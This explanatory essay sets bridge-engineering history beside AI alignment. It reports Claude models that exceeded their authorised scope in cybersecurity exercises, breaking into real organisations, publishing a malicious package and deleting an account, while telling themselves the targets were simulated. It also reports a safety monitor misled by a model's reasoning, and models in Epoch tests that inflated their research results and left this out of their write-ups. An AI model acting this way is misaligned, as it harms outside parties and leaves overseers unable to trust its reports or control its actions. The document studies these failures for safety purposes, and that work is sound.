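In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September it added a fourth incident and published a much fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

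All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which computers the model was allowed to attack.

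The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It read in a document that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a Python package, and that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, but the model had reached the real PyPI.

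When the model met PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet." In the next step it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. The model took more than a thousand further actions to publish the package. Most were attempts to obtain an email address that PyPI would accept, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new uploads. One of the computers leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

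The other three models made different mistakes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the machine and broke into a neighbouring system, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
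- An early version of Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by accident and tried eight times to give up. The command for giving up did not work, and it went on to break into somebody else's machine.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted relying too much on the models' stated beliefs.

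Its researchers had by then run experiments on the most serious case. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from the moment it chose its plan, changing what it saw. When the signs of a real network were stronger, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the network might be real rose from 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When a line of text stated that the machine was on the public internet, the model never used the real PyPI, though it looked for a simulated one in 22 per cent of reruns.

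Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them carry on. It found no single cause, but it regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on a few impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure and stop. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. Telford made a similar choice when he left stiffening trusses out of the Menai Bridge.

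### Old checks on stronger models

One of Anthropic's monitors fits the bridge pattern best, because reading a model's reasoning was a sensible way to catch dangerous behaviour until the reasoning became misleading. The monitor uses another Claude model to read what a model has written and done, and flags anything dangerous. When Anthropic ran it on the records of the incidents, it flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's. The newer model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

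The length of the task may be another factor that designers could once ignore. The researchers inserted a reminder that only certain computers were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. In a short conversation the instructions are always recent, but Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions.

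The parallel is weaker in one respect, because a longer girder of the same section always buckles more easily, while a more capable model does not always behave worse. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Most of its older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both averaged less than 2. Biased reasoning was common before it caused any known damage, as Sibly and Walker's explanation would suggest, but further training has reduced it. In a separate experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more of the stopping tasks and similar ones averaged 2.8.

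### Was it a warning of the kind bridge engineers missed?

Anthropic had already reported smaller signs. One model reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business test, and another searched a computer for users' credentials. The company had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and its pre-release tests did not include an impossible task in a setting that looked partly real.

These signs resemble the rattling ties at the Tay, partly because both were hard to interpret at the time. Automated checks found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. Nearly all of these episodes were harmless, and nobody could have investigated each one as a possible disaster.

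The incidents themselves were a much clearer warning, and Anthropic did respond. It searched about 481 million records for similar cases, added the scenarios to its tests, and installed monitors that can halt a run. It also gave METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, access to staff and records for an independent investigation. A better network setup alone would not have been enough, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic reported this in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

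The closest bridge case is probably the Millennium Bridge. Nobody died, investigators could repeat the failure, and they found a remedy before they agreed on a cause. But Arup could calculate how much damping the bridge needed and then add a wide margin, whereas nobody can calculate how much training a model needs to stop behaving this way. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in about a third. These rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour, but Anthropic does not know by how much. By the standard applied to the bridges, this failure mode has no accepted predictive explanation yet.

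### Two studies of past disasters

Two papers from 2026 look for warning signs in the organisations that build AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers knew that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

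Barkett and colleagues compare *Challenger* with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They find four mechanisms at work:

- Pressure to deliver shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution.
- Past success passes for evidence of safety.
- Information about danger does not reach the people who could act on it.
- Outside overseers lose their independence.

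They see all four mechanisms in today's AI companies and argue that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster. Some of the same mechanisms appear in the bridge cases. General Pasley approved the Dee Bridge because similar bridges were standing, and Theodore Cooper refused an independent reviewer for the Quebec Bridge.

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them so well. Like a list of famous bridge collapses, the cases therefore show how organisations drift but not how often the drift ends in disaster. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", since a company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They propose checking whether revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest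 drift.

Anthropic's conduct could support either reading. Its choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 looks like a response to pressure to deliver, but it also published the story, which a company that hides bad news would not have done.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw six lessons from accident research that they think the AI industry has not learned. Some overlap with the mechanisms above, such as bad incentives, constant time pressure and a culture that suppresses bad news. The most distinctive is that safe components do not make a safe system. They argue that no single part failed at Chernobyl and that the accident came from how the parts interacted. They therefore object to treating a model's test scores, including alignment scores, as evidence of safety. They also reject the idea that AI is too new for ordinary safety engineering, and think talk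 of human extinction distracts from present harms.

The 2026 incidents partly support this. An open connection, vague instructions and a command that did not work all contributed, and none of these was a property of a model. But the model also mattered, since in the simulated exercise the rate of severely harmful behaviour ranged from 12 per cent for one Claude model to 82 per cent for another. Kroll and colleagues' emphasis on organisations makes technical work easy to underrate, though they do not dismiss it.

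They admit that their list is incomplete and that hardly anyone has tested whether the usual remedies, such as documenting a model's limitations, improve safety. A basic difficulty in testing this is that a system can be unsafe even if it has never had an accident.

### Failures that nobody could study afterwards

After the Quebec collapse, engineers built a model of the broken chord and crushed it to find out what had happened. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, there might be nobody able to hold an inquiry. Barkett and colleagues also warn that a large AI failure might be too hard to interpret for anyone to learn from it.

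Soares's third problem is a version of this argument. Developers can test an AI system only while it lacks the power to do great harm, and it may behave differently once it has that power. He compares this to testing a future dictator by letting him run a town whose people can still throw him out. A good theory of how the system thinks might let developers predict what it will do once it is powerful, but a theory can pass every available test and still fail outside their range. Newton's mechanics was extremely successful but is badly wrong near the speed of light, and the advance hints of this were small, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

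Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that no such sudden gap exists. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and wrote the essay to rebut a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that there are many stages between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but could not conquer anyone. They expect AI systems to pass through such stages, where developers can find and fix problems along the way.

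The 2026 incidents fit this reply fairly well. The models did real but limited harm, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. But small failures help only if large ones happen in the same way. Engineers learned nothing about buckling from shorter girders that tore in tension. The history of bridge collapses cannot establish whether AI has a failure mode that appears only at the largest scale, since no collapse threatened more than the people on or near the bridge.

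### Tests that affect the result

Unlike steel, AI models sometimes behave differently because they are being tested. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm, it admitted this 13 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when they described its answer as a private note.

In the simulated version of the exercise, the newer models seemed to behave worse when they recognised the test, whereas the usual fear is that models will behave better. The newer models did severe harm only after writing that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so the test may exaggerate how dangerous they would be in the real world, but Anthropic cannot tell how much of the result would carry over.

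Bridge tests could also mislead. The foundry's tests for the Dee bridge, for example, missed the off-centre load. Engineers can correct such an error once they know about it, because iron responds to the same load in the same way each time. Correcting a test of an AI model, however, may itself help the model detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Researchers can try to overcome this by looking inside the model. Anthropic examined 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated. In 44 of them, Anthropic's tools detected a signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

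### Knowing what to specify

Writing down everything that an AI system's developers and users intend is much harder than specifying that a bridge must carry known loads without falling. Kroll and colleagues complain that AI developers have largely stopped trying, because they assume that the usual methods for specifying software do not apply to machine learning.

Bridge engineering and AI alignment differ less than they seem to, because bridge specifications have also been incomplete. The specifications for the Tay Bridge did not mention wind, and the codes used for the Millennium Bridge left out the sideways force a crowd exerts. Bridge specifications are clear today partly because engineers added to them after each failure.

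Clearer instructions also helped in the 2026 cases. In reruns from the point where Opus 4.7 found the real company, it accessed the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. But no list of prohibitions can cover everything, and nobody should have to tell a model not to publish malicious software to strangers.

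The deeper difficulty may be finding the right concepts. Shaw says the hardest problem in the theory of bridges was identifying basic ideas such as force. Once engineers understood force clearly, they could calculate and measure it. Alignment researchers have no comparable quantity. Anthropic's staff sometimes disagreed, while investigating the incidents, about what it means for a model to hold a belief. In this respect alignment is less developed than bridge engineering was in the 1840s, when Stephenson could draw on two centuries of mechanics.

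### Systems that investigators can rerun

AI researchers have a large advantage over bridge engineers in investigating failures. Engineers still disagree about why the Dee girder broke, and nobody can rebuild the Tay Bridge and put it through the same storm with stronger ties. Anthropic had a complete record of every action, as well as the model itself, so it could repeatedly return to any moment, change one line and see what happened.

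The results are less exact than they appear. Some reruns started after the model had already done harm, which may have encouraged it to continue. Another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, and AI graders judged most of the results. Much can also depend on chance. The research model decided to stop, but in reruns from the same point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

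Copying a model or a bridge design also spreads its mistakes. In all four separate runs that made up the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same innocent company. The nearest equivalent in bridge building is the box girder. Engineers found similar weaknesses in dozens of box girder bridges at once, but a widely used AI model has far more copies.

### Practice before theory

Barnett and colleagues think AI will become safe the way other technologies did. Cars and aircraft became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. They argue that developers are already doing this with AI, making each generation of language models easier to control by fixing the problems that users ran into. One reader of Soares's essay thought it odd to call AI less scientific when researchers now have working systems to study.

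Those who argue that practice comes before theory are right about the order of events, since people built stone bridges long before anyone had a theory of them. Brunel objected to official rules partly because they would make the errors of the day permanent, and a theory of alignment written before capable models existed might have done the same. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane without an adequate theory of flight, and had to discard published aerodynamic tables because the figures were wrong.

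But the Wrights learned mainly through careful tests rather than crashes. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, had died in a glider in 1896, and they were determined not to die the same way. They flew their gliders as kites, practised low over sand and tested small wings in a wind tunnel, and they added an engine only once they could steer. Fairbairn took similar care by testing model tubes. Practice can come before theory without putting the public at risk. Anthropic's exercises were meant to be safe practice of this kind, but a configuration error was enough to put other people's computers at risk.

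Trial and error works best when small failures resemble large ones, as they do in stone arches but not in long iron girders. Barnett and colleagues in effect expect this resemblance to hold for alignment, while Soares expects it not to. So far there is evidence for both views. Anthropic's newest models are its best behaved on most of these tests, but a stronger model fooled a monitor that had caught a weaker one.

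## Whether decades of safety research could be compressed

In the bridge cases, a typical failure mode took about 30 years to go from first publication to a design rule, and engineers spent few of those years working on it. If alignment faces similar delays, AI might help shorten them, because AI systems already do some of the research. How much time they could save depends on what people are waiting for during those delays.

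### What filled the decades

Engineers could not predict some failures until the necessary mathematics had been developed. Nobody could calculate when a girder like the Dee's would buckle sideways until Prandtl and Michell solved the problem in 1899. The theory of stocky columns took 58 years to get right, from Engesser's first attempt in 1889 to Shanley's correction. Shanley's main contribution was a better idea of when a column starts to bend, which Engesser could in principle have had at the time of his first attempt.

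Explaining other failures required experiments. Arup could not have worked out by reasoning alone how hard people push on a swaying deck, so between July and December 2000 the firm put people on the Millennium Bridge and measured the force.

Engineers also had to wait for a structure large enough to show the problem, such as the long girders of the Dee Bridge or the heavily loaded chords at Quebec.

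Most of the time, though, the knowledge had been published but the profession had not adopted it. William Pole, for example, knew Rankine's figure for wind pressure and ignored it, so more research would not have helped him.

AI might shorten this wait by reading existing research. Engesser's method for latticing was in German, and Koiter's thesis on imperfections was in Dutch. An AI model could probably have found and translated both in minutes. But Szlapka would still have had no evidence that Engesser's method was better than his own.

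### Two estimates

Provis's paper on the Menai Bridge came 130 years before Scanlan's coefficients. Faster research could have removed much of the last 31 years, which followed the Tacoma Narrows collapse. Farquharson had a model in a wind tunnel before the bridge fell, and Theodorsen had published his equations for wings in 1934. Measuring Scanlan's coefficients takes a short section of deck, some springs and a wind tunnel, all of which researchers had in the 1940s. If they had still needed five to ten years to build the models, run the tests and agree on the results, the method would have arrived between 1945 and 1950, 21 to 26 years earlier than it did.

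Compressing this research would not have prevented the Tacoma Narrows collapse, because the time saved would have come after it. In the 99 years before the collapse, engineers had solved the problem in practice by stiffening their decks, and then stopped doing so. Faster research in the 1930s would have helped only if someone had asked whether a light deck might oscillate, but designers thought the earlier collapses had other causes.

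For the Silver Bridge, the answer is different for fracture research than for corrosion research. The theory of fracture took 43 years to develop, from Griffith in 1920 to Paris and Erdogan in 1963. Much of that work was thinking, and the tests needed only cracked samples and a machine to load them. If faster research had saved 30 of those years, inspectors could have had the theory by 1933, five years after the bridge opened.

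Research on corrosion would have been much harder to speed up, and faster thinking would have saved very little time. The crack in eyebar 330 took up to 39 years to grow to a tenth of an inch. To measure directly how fast such a crack grows, engineers have to leave stressed steel in country air and wait. They can make a crack grow faster with higher stress or a more corrosive liquid, but then they have to guess how the result applies to a bridge.

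These are rough guesses, but the arithmetic behind them is general. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a delay of *T* years, and AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, the delay becomes

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If thinking took 20% of the time (*p* = 0.2) and became 100 times faster (*s* = 100), Tacoma's 130 years would become 104. With *p* at 0.7 and the same speedup, the 43 years for fracture would become 13. Thirty years of work can fit into one only if everything except the thinking took less than a year, however fast the thinking gets. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of how academics use ChatGPT, makes the similar point that speeding up some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain slow.

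### Where AI already helps

AI now proves major theorems, so engineers who need new mathematics could wait far less time than Victorian engineers did. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* contrasts mathematics, where AI has solved open problems, with biology and chemistry, where it has changed much less. The buckling of a beam is a well-defined problem, with a known shape, a known material and one number to find, so solving it would probably not take 52 years today.

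Few problems in alignment are that well defined. Researchers have not agreed on what to calculate, so there is often no theorem to prove. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is still fairly hopeful about theory. In an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, he described plans to automate much of it, with AI models proposing conjectures, looking for counterexamples and checking proofs. He does not expect a complete proof of safety. Even showing that one family of training methods runs into a fundamental obstacle would be useful, because companies could then abandon those methods.

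The evidence is stronger for narrower tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to improve it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start did not improve the results.

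All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could always measure their progress. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. That is encouraging, but the Quebec chord had over 20 times the cross-section of the largest column in the American tests, and nobody knows how far beyond its tested scale an alignment method will keep working.

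An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), addressed the harder problem of how to supervise AI systems that are smarter than their supervisors. In the experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one. The score was 0 if the student did no better than its teacher and 1 if the student reached its full ability. The Decoder reports that two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and that nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days. According to the article's headline, the results then vanished in production.

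### Research that people still have to check

The research group Epoch AI tested two models on something closer to open-ended research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training AI, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed down training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

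Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. The records show that this was deliberate. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Newer models that had probably memorised the human method still failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

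OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sounds more optimistic. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. This is compatible with Epoch's result, since AI does best on well-defined tasks. OpenAI also expects bottlenecks to hold back the overall pace of research.

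Other sciences show where those bottlenecks may appear. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. But about 44 per cent of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports that 46 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI output. The survey may overrepresent heavy users of AI because it recruited through online panels.

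A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Alignment research includes both kinds of checking. Researchers can find out within hours whether a new method raises a benchmark score. They may have to wait until a much stronger model exists to find out whether the method still works in it, just as bridge engineers had to wait for a long enough girder.

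### Why elapsed time matters

Some alignment researchers argue that solving a problem takes a certain number of years as well as a certain amount of work. One result often has to come before work on the next can begin, so doubling the number of researchers does not halve the time. Then everyone who could build a dangerous system has to understand and apply the results. Critics also need time to raise objections, and teachers to write textbooks. General acceptance can take decades, as it did for plate tectonics, though mathematicians can accept a new theorem within months.

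The bridge cases support both sides. The tangent modulus for columns took 72 years to enter the American code. But Britain had the interim Merrison rules a year after the Milford Haven collapse, because the government had dozens of similar bridges and could restrict their traffic. Alignment could resemble the Merrison case, since few companies train the strongest models. Irving thinks fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could substantially slow AI development if they agreed to. With so few people involved, a good rule could be adopted quickly if they wanted one.

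Others think that people and AI working together could fit decades of progress into months. They accept that the missing ideas may be deep, but point out that people already know a great deal about physics and computation, and have somewhere to start even on consciousness and morality. On this view, someone with a good framework could use a capable model to develop it very fast.

By the formula above, this works only if nearly all the remaining work is thinking. People also need to trust what the AI produces. Epoch's researchers caught the inflated results by finding the repeated runs in the models' submissions and records. A flaw in a long philosophical argument might leave no such trace, so it would be much harder to catch. The same models would also speed up research on making AI more capable. If both kinds of research go ten times as fast, alignment researchers have no more time than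 before to prepare for each new level of capability.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think mathematics and simulation will speed up most, fields that depend on slow experiments less, and human decisions hardly at all. They compare the situation to living through a century of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

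Faster construction would have left bridge engineers very little time to act on warnings. West Gate fell 135 days after Milford Haven did, while its designers were still strengthening it. If construction had gone ten times as fast and checking no faster, the designers would have had less than two weeks. At Quebec, the two days between McLure's last measurement and the collapse would have shrunk to about five hours.

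### When a delay is worth its cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery. A patient can wait for safer methods but may die of the disease first. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 if it went well. On these assumptions, building it immediately is better for them than never building it unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to roughly 40 years.

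Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. A simplified version of his model shows how this works. Let *m* be the yearly risk of dying from other causes, here 1/40, and let *q* be the risk that a launch ends in disaster, which falls at a rate *k* each year. Someone who waits *t* years has a chance of e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *q*) of reaching the long life afterwards. This chance is greatest when *q* has fallen to

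*m*/(*m* + *k*)

Suppose the risk *q* starts at 50 per cent. If research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. If research halves it each year, the best wait is under four years, because the risk falls so fast. If research cuts it by only 2 per cent a year, deaths during the wait outweigh the reduction in risk, and it is best not to wait. Bostrom's full model gives the same pattern, and the best wait is usually under ten years.

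The answer depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom leaves out future generations but notes that counting them can justify very long delays. The answer also depends on *k*, which nobody knows and may change over time. The risk of flutter rose after 1909 as engineers built lighter decks, then fell quickly once they began testing models after 1940. If progress on alignment also depends on seeing failures in capable systems, a year's delay before those systems exist is worth less than a year's delay afterwards. Bostrom often favours moving quickly to a very capable system and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

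Supporters of a gradual transition make a similar argument. They would rather have an extra year with systems that are nearly dangerous than an extra year before anyone builds them. Researchers could then experiment on systems similar to the dangerous ones, and governments tend to act only once they can see a problem. Some supporters want to move fast now, while few companies can compete and before spare computing power builds up and makes later progress more sudden. This seems risky, because it gives up certain time now for a later slowdown that may not happen.

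Fairbairn's gradual approach worked because he loaded his model tubes until they broke. Railway engineers had also worked up gradually to the girders of the Dee bridge, but they learned nothing about buckling from years of successful service.

Irving doubts that even a gradual approach will produce the right evidence. Everything researchers know comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects a sharp change once models are better than the people supervising them. He gives the example of a model his team at Google DeepMind trained to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. He thinks superintelligence could arrive in two or three years, though it might take 10 or 20, and he wants governments to slow development now.

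### A delay of six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

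Six weeks is a long time in that race, but a delay of that length may barely change when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

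A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the pause was a real delay, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside the company would probably expose it.

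Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop the next ones. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress. All these estimated delays are medians of very wide ranges.

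Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, and says little about international agreements. They disagree largely about how long alignment will take.

A postponement of two or three days is shorter than even the fastest responses to a bridge failure. The federal report on Tacoma took nearly five months, and Arup's formula and the interim Merrison rules each took about a year. But six weeks of careful work on existing models could still be useful, even if Anthropic's delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Between July and September 2026, for example, the company replaced its first explanation of its models' break-ins with a much better one.

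### Choosing a number of years

The 30-year median from the bridge cases is a poor guide to how long a slowdown should last. Engineers neglected the problems for much of that time, whereas companies and governments already employ people to work on alignment. It is fairer to compare the years after a collapse, when engineers were looking for an answer. They needed less than a year for the latticing at Quebec. For flutter, they needed about 10 years to develop reliable tests and 31 to develop a general method. They still have no answer for corrosion after 59 years. Bostrom's delays of less than 10 years would have been long enough for the box girders but not for flutter.

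Bridge engineers found answers quickly when they could reproduce the failure and already understood the underlying mechanics. AI researchers can reproduce many failures but have no comparable theory to explain them. Compressing decades of safety research into a year or two therefore looks optimistic, unless AI turns out to be good at finding the missing concepts. Seven cases are too few to narrow the range much further.

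The bridge cases are more informative about how to use a delay. Engineers made progress when they spent the time breaking physical models or measuring a force, but they learned nothing about latticing from 25 years without a serious failure. They could also act before they had a theory, as they did with the 56-pound rule for wind, because they knew that more steel would help. Alignment researchers do not yet know what the equivalent of more steel would be, and a slowdown of any length would give them time to look for it.
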